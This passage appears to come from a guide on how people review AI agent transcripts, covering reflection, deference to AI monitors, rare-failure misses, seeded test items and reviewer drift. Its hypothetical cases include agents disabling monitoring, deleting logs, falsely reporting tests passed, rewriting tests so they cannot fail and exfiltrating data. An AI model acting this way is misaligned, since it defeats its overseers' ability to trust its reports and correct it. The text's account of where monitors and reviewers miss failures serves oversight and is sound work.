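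Costa Filho and colleagues expected deliberate reflection to work the same way, since it includes a search for contrary findings. They suggest it may have failed because people judge how well they are doing largely from a general belief about their own ability, which a single case does little to change. Another possible reason is that the students also listed supporting findings and reported their confidence only after choosing among three diagnoses. Having just rejected two alternatives may make people too confident in the diagnosis they chose.

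For an evaluator, the simplest form of structured reflection is one extra question on the review form, answered before the reviewer writes a probability: "What is the strongest reason this verdict could be wrong?" This is worth trying, but the evidence comes from questions quite unlike agent transcripts, so a team should check with seeded items whether it improves calibration.

### Learning from finished cases

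Reflection on finished cases has improved later performance. In a 2012 experiment by Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, medical students practised on cases of chest pain and jaundice. Those who used structured reflection did worse than the others on an immediate test with new cases, but better a week later, because their scores had risen while the others' had fallen. A team that tested its reviewers right after such an exercise might wrongly conclude that the exercise had failed.

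Guidance makes structured reflection more useful. Mamede and Schmidt report that students learned more when teachers told them which diagnoses to consider, or gave them a form that an expert had already filled in. A review team could collect completed forms for transcripts with known answers and have new reviewers study them.

Reflection has also helped people outside medicine. Giada Di Stefano and colleagues asked trainees at an outsourcing company to spend the last 15 minutes of the day writing about what they had learned, while others kept working. Those who wrote did better on the final training test. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples, Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli found that debriefs, in which people discuss a recent task and what to do differently, improved performance by about 25% on average.

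Both results concern performance, so they don't show that reflection improves calibration. People in a debrief often know how the task turned out. Reviewers who discuss a week of transcripts without knowing which verdicts were right have much less to learn from. Debriefs would be more useful on transcripts whose correct verdicts are already known from a fuller log or a panel.

### Why a second look helps

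Reflection might work by drawing attention to neglected evidence, by making people less confident in general, or by slowing them down. The medical experiments give little support to the second explanation, since neither the Brazilian students nor those in Lambe's study became less confident.

Slowing down isn't enough either. Mamede and Schmidt describe studies in which researchers told people to consider every relevant finding before making a diagnosis, or warned them to watch for misleading details. Neither instruction helped, and accuracy sometimes fell. They conclude that people need a first diagnosis to test against the evidence. Their earlier review, *Reflection in Medical Diagnosis* (2017), also found the clearest benefits when instructions made doctors confront evidence from the case.

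But the kind of evidence may matter less than the form's design implies. In *Think Twice*, Mamede, Hautz and colleagues (2020) had physicians revisit difficult cases after a first diagnosis. Accuracy improved whatever kind of evidence they looked for. Mamede and Schmidt accept that going through a case again can help as much as the full procedure. The dermatology experiment can't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of looking again, because the puzzle group did not spend those three and a half minutes studying the pictures.

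The most likely explanation is that people notice more when they return to the evidence with an answer already in mind. If so, a reviewer could get most of the gain in accuracy by recording a verdict, reopening the log and deciding again. Full structured reflection takes longer, but it leaves a record of the reasoning that a colleague can check.

Teams also have to decide which cases need a second look. Letting reviewers decide for themselves is risky. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised experiment with medical residents, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy. Residents wanted to consult another source in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that chance could explain. They reported more mental effort on the cases they got wrong, so effort may be a better signal than confidence. A team could also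 require a second look whenever a mistake would have serious consequences, however sure the reviewer feels.

### When more thought makes things worse

Someone who reflects without learning the right answer may only find better arguments for a mistake. Mamede and Schmidt describe an experiment that supports this. On complex cases, residents diagnosed more accurately after reflecting, but students did worse than when they answered intuitively. On simple cases, reflection helped the students but not the residents, who found those cases easy.

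Mamede and Schmidt reply that reflection helps people use knowledge they already have, so it works when a case is difficult for them but within their reach. This explanation fits the experiment well, but it is harder to use to predict when reflection will help, because reviewers who lack the relevant knowledge may not realise they lack it. The teaching experts who accepted the wrong account of cell division could have filled in a reflection form carefully and still missed the error.

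The written cases in these experiments contained everything needed for a diagnosis, so participants could only reinterpret them. Evaluators have an advantage because they can often get new evidence, for example by running the agent's code. Reflection is most useful when it leads to a check like this. In the sales report case, requesting a report that nobody had opened before would show whether first requests were still slow.

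### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

However, looking for more evidence doesn't always correct a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Confirmation bias*, named after the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. In their main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, so few participants knew the answers.

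For each question, participants first gave their own probability for each answer. They then saw an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, which they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a new probability. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave a final probability. Half also got a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who could earn $15 for every correct answer. Final accuracy was 73% with the list of research questions and 74% without it. The AI was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by accepting every answer it gave.

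Participants' own explanations suggest what went wrong. In the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues report that people often became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. Finding no contradiction is good evidence that the AI is right only if the search would probably have found one had it existed. For the items the AI got wrong, specialists judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. Similarly, a reviewer who skims the log and leaves the "findings against" column of a reflection form empty has learned very little.

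Confirmation bias may be only part of the explanation. GPT-4 gave wrong answers to only 12 of the questions, and online material about those 12 may have misled both the AI and the people checking it. Participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, so they had some ability to detect its mistakes.

Ten other people answered the questions with online research but no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored lower than almost all of those participants. Seeing the AI's answer may have pulled everyone towards its level of accuracy, which would help weak judges and hold back strong ones. Ten people are too few to establish this, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

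An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested a form of "consider the opposite". After giving their own probabilities, 192 people discussed four questions with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Before the discussion, half read arguments the model had written for both possible answers, and this half moved less towards the model's preferred answer. Someone who started at 50% and moved by their group's average amount would have ended at about 74% if they had read the arguments, compared with 83% if they had not.

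People who read both arguments were more cautious, and they were more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was not reliably higher. Their Brier scores were worse because they trusted the model too little on the three out of four questions it got right. Unlike in the medical experiments, considering alternatives seemed to lower confidence in general. Whether that improves calibration depends on how often the AI is wrong.

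### Recording a verdict before seeing the AI's

These experiments can't show whether it helps evaluators to record their own verdict before they see an AI monitor's, though people sometimes cite them when recommending it. All the participants who saw an AI's answer had given their own probability first. The experiments do show that giving a probability first isn't enough to stop people deferring to the AI. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, people's average probability for the model's answer rose from 53% to 81% after they talked to it.

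Most of those people knew little about the subject. Their own first answers were right only 55% of the time, so it was sensible to move towards the answers of a model that was right 75% of the time. This reasoning applies less to a reviewer who knows the codebase. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which people working with an AI had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did better when they exchanged fewer messages with the AI. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the AI's answer otherwise. That strategy uses what the person knows, but it doesn't protect them from the AI's mistakes on questions they can't answer themselves.

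An early verdict is still valuable as a record. Suppose a reviewer judges 200 seeded transcripts, then sees the monitor's verdicts and changes 30 of their own. If 12 of the changes correct a mistake and 18 introduce one, the reviewer has six fewer correct verdicts than before. A team that kept only the final verdicts could not discover this, nor could it tell whether an improvement in those verdicts came from the reviewer's own judgment or from the monitor.

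The agent's own claims, like the monitor's verdict, can influence a reviewer too early. Recchia and colleagues warn that evaluators may be biased merely by knowing or guessing what the AI would claim. In a transcript, the agent's closing message often contains such a claim. A reviewer could read the commands and their results first, record a probability, and only then read the agent's account of its work and the monitor's verdict. None of these experiments tried that order, but a team could test it by randomly assigning reviewers to read seeded transcripts in one order or the other.

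## What happens to judgment when failures are rare?

Reopening a transcript with a verdict in mind helps a reviewer notice evidence, but the reviewer still has to decide how much evidence justifies a flag. When failures are rare, that decision strongly affects how many failures the team misses and how much work the flags create. Suppose 1,000 transcripts contain 10 failures. One evaluator flags 80% of the failures and 10% of the other transcripts, while another flags 60% of the failures and 3% of the others. These are the same rates as in the earlier comparison of spring and autumn.

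| Standard | Flags | Real failures flagged | False alarms | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (80% and 10%) | 107 | 8 | 99 | 2 |
| Stricter (60% and 3%) | about 36 | 6 | about 30 | 4 |

As before, d′ is the same at both standards. The stricter evaluator spares colleagues about 70 false alarms but misses twice as many failures. If each flag takes half an hour to check, finding the two extra failures takes about 35 hours. That is little time to spend if the agents were disabling their own monitoring, but a lot if they were slightly exaggerating their progress.

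An evaluator of the same ability who only wanted to minimize mistakes would need stronger evidence to flag a transcript than either of the other two. They would flag about two of the 1,000 transcripts and miss nearly nine of the ten failures, but they would make only about nine mistakes in total, compared with the looser evaluator's 101. Percent correct was already misleading in the earlier comparison, and here an evaluator would score highest on it by passing almost everything.

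An evaluator can be well calibrated and still miss many failures. The stricter evaluator passes about 964 transcripts, of which 4 are failures. If they were 99.6% sure of every pass, they would be perfectly calibrated but would still miss 40% of the failures.

### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The share of tools they missed was four times as high when 1% of the images contained a tool as when 50% did, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016). Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. False alarms were less common when tools were rare, which suggests that the volunteers had mostly become more reluctant to report a tool rather than worse at spotting one.

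Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes a study in which radiologists read 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer. With the radiologists' consent, Wolfe's group also added the 100 cases to a hospital's normal screening work over many months. In North America, screening finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women. The radiologists missed about 30% of the added cancers, more than double their miss rate when half the cases showed cancer. Wolfe suggests that low prevalence may cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prevalence, because reading cases for an experiment differs from routine work in other ways.

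Wolfe and Michael Van Wert explain the effect with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before identifying something as a target and one for how long the person searches before giving up. When targets are rare, people may require more evidence and stop searching sooner. A transcript reviewer might likewise become less willing to call an odd command a failure, and may stop reading a long transcript sooner if nothing has turned up.

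Being dangerous doesn't seem to make a target easier to notice. In *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* (Zsido, Hout and colleagues, 2024), people missed rare targets more often than common ones, whether or not the targets were threatening. A team therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewers will notice a failure just because it is serious.

### How large the shift is

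The best summary of this research is a July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It combines 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, of people's performance when 1% to 30% of images contained a target and when 40% to 60% did.

People were much readier to answer "absent" when targets were rare. The average effect on the criterion was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The statistic g is the difference between conditions in standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. The minus sign means that people required more evidence to answer "present" at low prevalence. Sensitivity did not change reliably (g = 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professional screeners and radiologists shifted about as much as novices, and larger drops in prevalence went with larger shifts.

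The shift was also larger in experiments where people learned after every image whether they were right. This result is less certain than the main one, because it comes from comparing different experiments and the confidence interval only just excludes zero. Feedback summaries at the end of a block of images had no detectable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

The true shift may be smaller than 1.80. Smaller experiments tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small experiments with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the experiments are a more likely explanation. However, they included only published work and could get usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. The direction of the shift is much more certain, because the range they predict for future experiments lies entirely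 on the "stricter" side.

### When the category grows instead

Under other conditions, people become less strict about what counts as a target as targets become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, they made blue ones rarer for some students. By the end, these students called some dots blue that they had earlier called "not blue", while students who saw a constant mix did not change.

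This still happened when the researchers told students that blue dots would definitely become rarer, asked them to be consistent, or paid them for being consistent.

In another experiment, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 study proposals. After 96 proposals, the researchers made unethical ones rarer for some participants, who then rejected more of the ethically ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. This task is closer to transcript review than searching for a tool in a picture is, because participants read text and applied a standard that leaves room for judgment. Levari and colleagues tested warnings and payment only with the dots, so those measures might work better with written cases.

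If reviewers flag more borderline cases as clear failures become rare, they could hide real progress. Suppose that in March a batch of transcripts contains 100 clear failures and 200 borderline cases, and reviewers flag 90% of the clear failures and 20% of the borderline cases, for a total of 130 flags. By September the developer has eliminated 90 of the clear failures. If reviewers still flag 90% of the remaining ten but now flag 60% of the 200 borderline cases, they raise 129 flags. Based on those totals, the team would report almost no improvement.

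Widening a category is sometimes reasonable. In Harvard Gazette's *Harvard researchers may have answer to why you're never satisfied* (2018), Daniel Gilbert gives the example of an emergency doctor, who can reasonably make a patient with a broken arm wait while treating gunshot victims, but not on a quiet day. A review team looking for the worst remaining problems for developers to fix can also move on to milder ones, but it has to keep the same standard when comparing one model's failure rate with another's.

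### How feedback decides the direction

Feedback largely explains why these two lines of research found opposite shifts. Caruso and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Lyu and others, in which people categorised items with or without feedback after each one on whether they were right. As members of a category became rare, people widened the category if they got no feedback and narrowed it if they did.

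Someone who gets feedback soon learns that targets are rare and that "no" is nearly always the right answer. Without feedback, a person only notices that they keep answering "no", so they may begin to doubt their idea of what a target looks like and accept weaker examples.

In more realistic tasks, the effects of rarity with and without feedback are less clearly opposite. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), novices and experts looked for the cancer-associated white blood cells from the calibration experiment described earlier. With feedback, both groups became stricter when these cells were rare. Without it, neither group's standard changed significantly. An experiment on road hazards also found the low-prevalence effect only with feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), people who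 judged skin lesions without feedback widened the category, but only slightly.

People's judgments may depend on how common they expect targets to be, and feedback is only one way of learning that. The radiologists who missed more cancers in the clinic did not learn the answer after each case, but they knew from experience that cancer was rare. Expectations can also make people too ready to report a target, as happened in a 2025 experiment by Kunar and colleagues when feedback exaggerated how many cancers people were missing.

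Transcript reviewers may therefore narrow their definition of some failures while broadening their definition of others. The one-sided feedback described earlier should make them stricter about what counts as a failure when colleagues check their flags, as with claims about unrun tests. They rarely learn whether a vague progress report was misleading, so they may start to count more of these reports as failures. The total number of flags could stay level while both changes happen.

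Repeating seeded items would show whether reviewers' standards have shifted, provided the items include both clear failures and borderline cases. Reviewers have become too strict about what counts as a failure if they start to miss the clear ones. If they start to flag borderline items they used to pass, their definition of failure has widened.

Reviewers are unlikely to feel unsure when they miss a rare failure. In *You shall not pass*, an experiment on detecting fake IDs, people made more errors on mismatched faces when mismatches were rare, and they were comparatively confident in those errors. This is another reason not to rely on reviewers' own doubts to choose which passes get a second look.

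### Remedies that add known failures

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not reduce it. Video recording improved detection generally, but people still detected rare targets less reliably than common ones.

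One change of instructions did eliminate the effect. People picked the item that most resembled a target instead of deciding whether a target was present. The effect returned when researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the chosen item really was a target. A review form could similarly have a required field for the most suspicious passage in each transcript. That might make reviewers search more thoroughly, but they would still have to decide whether the passage was a failure.

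Adding known targets has worked better. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues gave people 1,000 simulated luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a weapon. At intervals, the researchers inserted blocks of 40 images, half with weapons, and gave feedback on those. People then missed no more of the rare weapons than they did when weapons were common, but they also raised more false alarms, so their ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without stayed about the same. Chen and Howe note that this ability did improve in later studies of airport screeners and of people who read cervical cancer tests. They add that the benefit of such a block can fade within a few dozen images.

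Becker and colleagues spread the known targets through the task, which avoids taking people off their normal work for long. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among L shapes in 250 images, 10% of which contained a T. The researchers mixed in 50 extra images, called probes, that all contained a T, and gave the students feedback on these. The probes raised detection in the other images about as much as a single block of 50 extra images did.

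The benefit was mostly limited to targets like those in the probes. In the second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every probe contained the same letter, people became better at finding that letter but not the other one. When 20% of the probes contained the second letter, people became modestly better at finding it too.

Eye tracking in a third experiment, with 32 people, suggested a reason. Detection rose from 68% without probes to 76% with them. With probes, people looked first at shapes that resembled the more frequently probed letter, but they did not inspect more of each image before giving up. A review team that adds only false test reports to its queue as probes may therefore teach reviewers where to look for those, without helping them detect an agent that copies data to an outside server.

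The fourth experiment tested whether feedback on the probes was necessary. Detection rose with or without it, from 69% to 74% on average, so the probes probably worked mainly by making targets seem more common. People who got feedback did better overall, but the analysis does not show that they gained more from the probes, so the two groups may simply have differed. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because someone who misses a probe won't otherwise know it contained a target.

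Making failures seem common can require many seeded failures. In the first experiment, the probes raised the share of images with a target from 10% to 25%. Raising the share of failures from 1% to 25% in a queue of 1,000 transcripts would require adding 320 seeded failures. Reading those would take a long time when a transcript fills dozens of pages, though a smaller increase might still help.

Seeding can also distort an evaluator's probabilities. Suppose seeding leads a reviewer to believe that 25% of transcripts are failures, and given that belief, the reviewer correctly gives one transcript a 50% chance of being a failure. If the real rate is 1%, the same evidence implies a chance of only about 3%. A team that seeds heavily should either adjust the probabilities afterwards or tell reviewers the real failure rate. Telling them might weaken the benefit of seeding, but Chen and Howe's participants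 knew about the added targets and still became more willing to report one.

### Airports and breast screening

Airport security has used known targets for years. Becker and colleagues describe threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly detection rate falls below a set standard must take more training.

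A review team could make something similar by copying a sound transcript and deleting the commands that ran the tests. The agent's truthful claim that all tests passed would then have no support, while the rest of the transcript would still look like real work. The team would have to tell the reviewer promptly that the failure was planted, so that nobody reported it to the developer.

Detection rates rose in airports that adopted threat image projection compared with airports that did not, and screeners said the system made the work more engaging. The comparison is weak evidence that the images improve detection, because airports that adopt the system may differ in other ways. Performance data from the system are classified, so outside researchers can't easily check how well it works or which images help most.

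Chen and Howe compared having a second person read each image with using catch trials, which are extra images that always contain a target. They tested both systems on volunteers, mostly students. The first simulated Australian breast screening, in which two radiologists read each X-ray and a third resolves any disagreement. In the second, one person read each image and spent the time saved on catch trials, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Reviewers also checked some of the first readers' decisions under both systems.

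In Chen and Howe's first experiment, the targets were letters. Catch trials probably increased detection. They may also have slightly improved sensitivity, but the evidence for that was weak. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours and were easy to confuse with the background. Detection probably increased again, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity did not improve. Chen and Howe concluded that they could not recommend a clinical trial. Each experiment had only 14 first readers, so either could have missed a modest improvement.

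The difference between the letters and the discs may indicate when seeding would help a review team. A person who notices a T can be sure that it is a T. In Becker and colleagues' experiments, which also used letters, false alarms stayed below about 2% with or without probes. Similarly, a reviewer who checks a complete log for a test command can usually tell whether it is there. Judging whether a summary is misleading is harder, and more like deciding whether a blurred disc is a tumour. In such cases, seeding may lead reviewers to flag more transcripts without getting any better at choosing which ones to flag.

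### Letting software thin the queue

A team can also remove transcripts that are probably sound, instead of adding known failures. The AI monitor in the earlier example flagged 644 of 10,000 sessions, and 153 of those were severe failures. Severe failures therefore made up about 24% of the flagged sessions, compared with 1.8% of all sessions. Reading only the flagged sessions saves time and, if the low-prevalence effect applies to transcripts, should also make the reviewer less likely to overlook a failure among them.

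MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, used a similar approach. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that each of the company's 21 AI judges looked for one kind of failure, such as bias or a false factual claim, but most of their flags were wrong. The company then chose a suitable model for each judge, rewrote many of the rubrics so that only clear and material failures counted, and ran most judges several times on each case, raising a flag only if every run found a failure.

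On a test set of 2,482 synthetic cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the real failures among them rose from 24 to 43. The share of flags that were right therefore rose from 0.6% to 48.9%. The comparison is imprecise because the researchers checked the earlier flags with both fixed rules and human assessment, but checked all the later ones by hand. They also used the same test set to choose the new settings, so the results may be worse on new cases.

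The researchers checked only the flagged cases, so nobody knows how many failures the filter missed. The judges caught all 570 severe failures that the company wrote to test them, but those failures were deliberately unambiguous. Some judges were tested on as few as 12 such cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 74%.

Subtle failures are more likely to get through when a judge must recognise them in every run. If a judge recognises a certain failure in 80% of runs and its errors are independent, it will recognise the failure in all of five runs only 33% of the time. Errors by the same model are probably not independent, which would make the loss smaller, but requiring unanimity still removes cases that are difficult for the judge. MagicSchool records split verdicts but does not send them to the main queue.

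The new rubrics also changed what counts as a failure. Ten of them told the judge to pass any judgment call, and six told it to fail a response only if the problem dominated it. The second rule may suit a judge of writing style, but it would be dangerous in agent safety, where one command among hundreds can delete a log. Rohlfs and colleagues say their approach would not suit front-line moderation. At MagicSchool, other safeguards operate in real time, and the judges only help staff decide how to improve the products.

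Checking a random sample of passed cases can reveal failures that either a filter or a reviewer missed, but the sample has to be large when failures are rare. Evaluators would need to check about 300 transcripts and find no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate among passed cases is below 1%.

Failures will be very rare in that sample, so the person reading it may miss the ones the audit is meant to find. The effects of a block with many targets can last for a few dozen images, so a team could try having reviewers read part of the sample straight after the filtered queue. The team could also seed the sample with known failures to estimate how many failures the reviewers are missing.

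### From pictures to transcripts

Most of this evidence comes from people who looked at a picture for a few seconds. The low-prevalence effect also occurs when people compare faces or classify single cells, so it doesn't depend on searching a cluttered image. That makes it more plausible that the effect also occurs in transcript review, but none of these experiments used agent transcripts.

Some of these mechanisms probably apply to transcript review better than others. Reviewers of long transcripts have to decide when to stop looking, as people searching a picture do, and their expectations probably influence what they look for. But a reviewer can search a log for every command of a certain kind, which a radiologist can't do with an X-ray. This should prevent some misses if the reviewer thinks of the right search.

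Other failures can't be seen in any one place. In the billing case, the evidence was a claim in the final message and the absence of a command anywhere else. The reviewer could read both the message and the log without connecting them. People can learn from known failures which shapes to look at first, but that may not help them much with this kind of reasoning.

The ethics proposals are more direct evidence that categories widen, because participants read them and judged them against a loose standard. A team could test its own reviewers for this effect with the design from *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*. In that experiment, students decided whether each of 240 written statements was part of a mental illness. The share of statements that clearly described mental illness fell in steps from 33% to about 4% for one group and stayed at 33% for the other. A team could replace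 the statements with short transcript excerpts and give feedback to half of each group, to see whether its reviewers become stricter, widen the category or stay the same.

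## Why do an evaluator's standards drift, and what holds them steady?

A reviewer's standard can drift even when failures stay equally common. The transcript they have just read can affect the next verdict, and their attention can lapse within a single session. Over weeks, they may become stricter or more lenient without noticing. When models start to behave in new ways, the team may also change its mind about what counts as a failure. That last change can be an improvement, so a team shouldn't try to prevent all drift.

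### From one case to the next

Suppose a reviewer reads a transcript in which an agent deletes its monitoring logs, then one in which another agent slightly exaggerates its progress. The exaggeration may look harmless beside the deleted logs. Psychologists call this contrast, where the judgment of the second case shifts away from the first. Or the reviewer may now expect dishonesty and read the exaggeration as another lie. This is assimilation, where the judgment shifts towards the first case.

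*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reports both contrast and assimilation when people rated the importance of single words in explanations of an AI system's output. Contrast could turn into assimilation when a word was strongly linked to the one before it. Reviewers might also judge two transcripts similarly if they see them as examples of the same problem, though rating words is a very different task.

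*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) lists both effects among judges of sports and talent contests. In courts and loan offices, by contrast, decisions tend to go against the one before. Daniel Chen and colleagues documented this in 2016 and attributed it mainly to the gambler's fallacy. People underestimate how often streaks occur by chance, so after several approvals they feel a refusal is due. A reviewer who has flagged three transcripts in a row may hesitate over a fourth for the same reason.

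Annotators sometimes notice that earlier cases influence their judgment. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported that after several highly subjective texts, they tended to score the next ones as less subjective, though nobody tested this impression. Early cases don't always affect later work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected an AI's labels on ten tables, and the accuracy of the AI's labels on the first three made no difference to their work on the other seven.

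The usual remedy is to randomize the order in which reviewers read transcripts. If a team reads all of one model's transcripts and then all of another's, any contrast between them affects how reviewers judge the second model. Mixing the transcripts, in a different order for each reviewer, spreads this effect over both models and makes the comparison fairer. But the verdict on any single transcript still depends partly on the transcripts the reviewer read before it.

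### Attention within a session

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. In his best-known experiment, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key when it occasionally made a double jump. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

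Mackworth's task was harder on attention than transcript review in one way, because each jump lasted only a moment, whereas a reviewer can reread a log at their own pace. But reviewers also have to remember what an agent did earlier to check what it claims later. Raja Parasuraman found in the 1970s that people became worse at telling signals from non-signals mainly when events came quickly and they had to compare each event with one in memory. In other vigilance tasks, they mostly became more reluctant to respond.

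People differ in how much their accuracy changes as they label images. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) examined 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 small pictures of things such as cats and trucks. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but eighteen workers' accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. Other people stayed accurate on the same pictures, so harder images don't explain the drops.

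Mou and colleagues looked closely at three of the eighteen, whose accuracy changed in ways that an average over the session would hide. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another fell to about 15% correct around images 100 to 120, then recovered completely. The third improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

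The eighteen workers were only 0.7% of the total, so large declines were rare in this short, easy task. The count also leaves out people who improved or declined less. Still, nine of the eighteen had passed the attention checks, which were ten easy items scattered through the session. The worker whose performance collapsed for about 20 images got nine of the ten checks right. There was one check for every 20 images, so a lapse that long would include only about one check. A review team that seeds one known failure into every 20 transcripts could miss an hour of poor reviewing in the same way.

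Longer working days seem to matter too. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading breast X-rays, who correctly cleared 83% of normal cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. This means they raised more false alarms, whereas Mackworth's watchers missed more signals. The drop may also reflect other differences between the sessions.

Some teams look for signs of inattention in the labels themselves. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) treats long runs of identical labels as one such sign. Three people labelled seven batches of texts, and the average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Runs of five or more became more common mainly for two of the annotators, in the same batches where agreement fell fastest.

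But longer runs may just reflect a different mix of cases. If three labels are equally common and arrive in random order, runs average 1.5. If one label's share rises to 60% and the others fall to 20% each, runs average about 1.8, even if the annotator considers every text carefully. The measure would be almost useless where failures are rare, because even a fully attentive reviewer who rightly passes 95% of transcripts will produce runs that average more than ten.

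### Across days and weeks

Exam boards have studied slower changes for decades, because a pupil's mark shouldn't depend on the day someone read the essay. In 2000, Peter Congdon and Joy McQueen reported on 16 raters who marked the writing of more than 8,000 schoolchildren over seven days. At the end, the raters marked the first day's scripts again. Ten of the 16 were significantly more severe or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

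A group average can hide drift in individual evaluators. George Leckie and Jo-Anne Baird (2011) found no significant overall drift among markers of a national writing test in England, but individual markers' severity was unstable over time. A review team's total number of flags may therefore hold steady while some reviewers become stricter and others more lenient.

Drift can become harder to notice as evaluators get used to a rubric. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who judged chatbot answers in two rounds and grew more comfortable with the criteria, but did not necessarily become more accurate. In the second round they paid more attention to references, but tended to count sources instead of asking whether they were real or relevant.

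Hidden repeats are one way to measure such changes. The team shows a reviewer some cases again later, under new identifiers, and compares the two verdicts. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*. Two researchers read 1,000 passages from scientific papers and decided whether each use of "rather than" annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days, without knowing which papers the passages came from. In each batch, 40 passages from early in the reading order appeared again later, so each person judged 80 repeats. Some time after that, both labelled another set that mixed passages from papers with passages written by AI models.

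The table shows their consistency on the repeats, and how often they found the phrase annoying in papers from 2026.

| | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats given the same label | 61 of 80 | 67 of 80 |
| Changed to "annoying" | 3 | 2 |
| Changed from "annoying" | 4 | 0 |
| Annoying, first batch | 11.5% | 5.6% |
| Annoying, second batch | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Annoying, later set | 17.9% | 5.0% |

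When a reviewer judges the same transcripts again, the direction of the changed verdicts matters more than their number. An inconsistent reviewer changes verdicts both ways, while one whose standard has shifted changes them mostly one way. Suppose a reviewer changes 14 of 80 repeated transcripts. If seven go from flag to pass and seven from pass to flag, the reviewer is probably just inconsistent. If 12 go from flag to pass and only two the other way, the reviewer has probably become more lenient, because a split that lopsided would happen by chance only about 1% of the time.

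The second annotator's rate nearly doubled between the batches but stayed flat within each. The hidden repeats could not have revealed this jump, because both showings of a passage fell within the same batch. To detect a change between March and September, a team has to repeat March's transcripts in September. The jump is uncertain, since the two batches contained different passages and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty.

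The first annotator felt that the phrase was becoming more annoying as the work went on, but the rate at which they marked it annoying did not rise in the two main batches. It rose in the later set, when the second annotator's rate fell. A reviewer's sense of their own drift is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it. Annoyance has no right answer, so the repeats could measure only whether the annotators were consistent.

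### When the standard itself should change

Suppose a team writes a rule in March that "all tests pass" is a false report if the log contains no test run. In June, a new model rewrites two tests so that they cannot fail, runs the tests, and reports that all tests pass. The rule doesn't count this report as false, although everyone on the team thinks it is. They add a requirement that the tests be the original ones. Their standard has changed, and it now describes more accurately what they wanted to catch.

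Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this process "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), which studied people who grade the output of language models. *RubricCraft* (2026) summarises the process this way: people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs changes the criteria, and some criteria depend on the particular outputs people have seen. If that is right, no team can write a complete rubric in advance, and a team that never revises its rubric is ignoring what its reviewers have learned.

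*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on the idea with a tool that derives scoring criteria by comparing outputs that share a score with those that don't. It points out that newly discovered criteria must also combine into rules that account for every case. A rule a team writes in response to one striking transcript may give absurd results on ordinary ones. The ban on rewriting tests, for example, would flag an agent that openly corrected a faulty test at the user's request.

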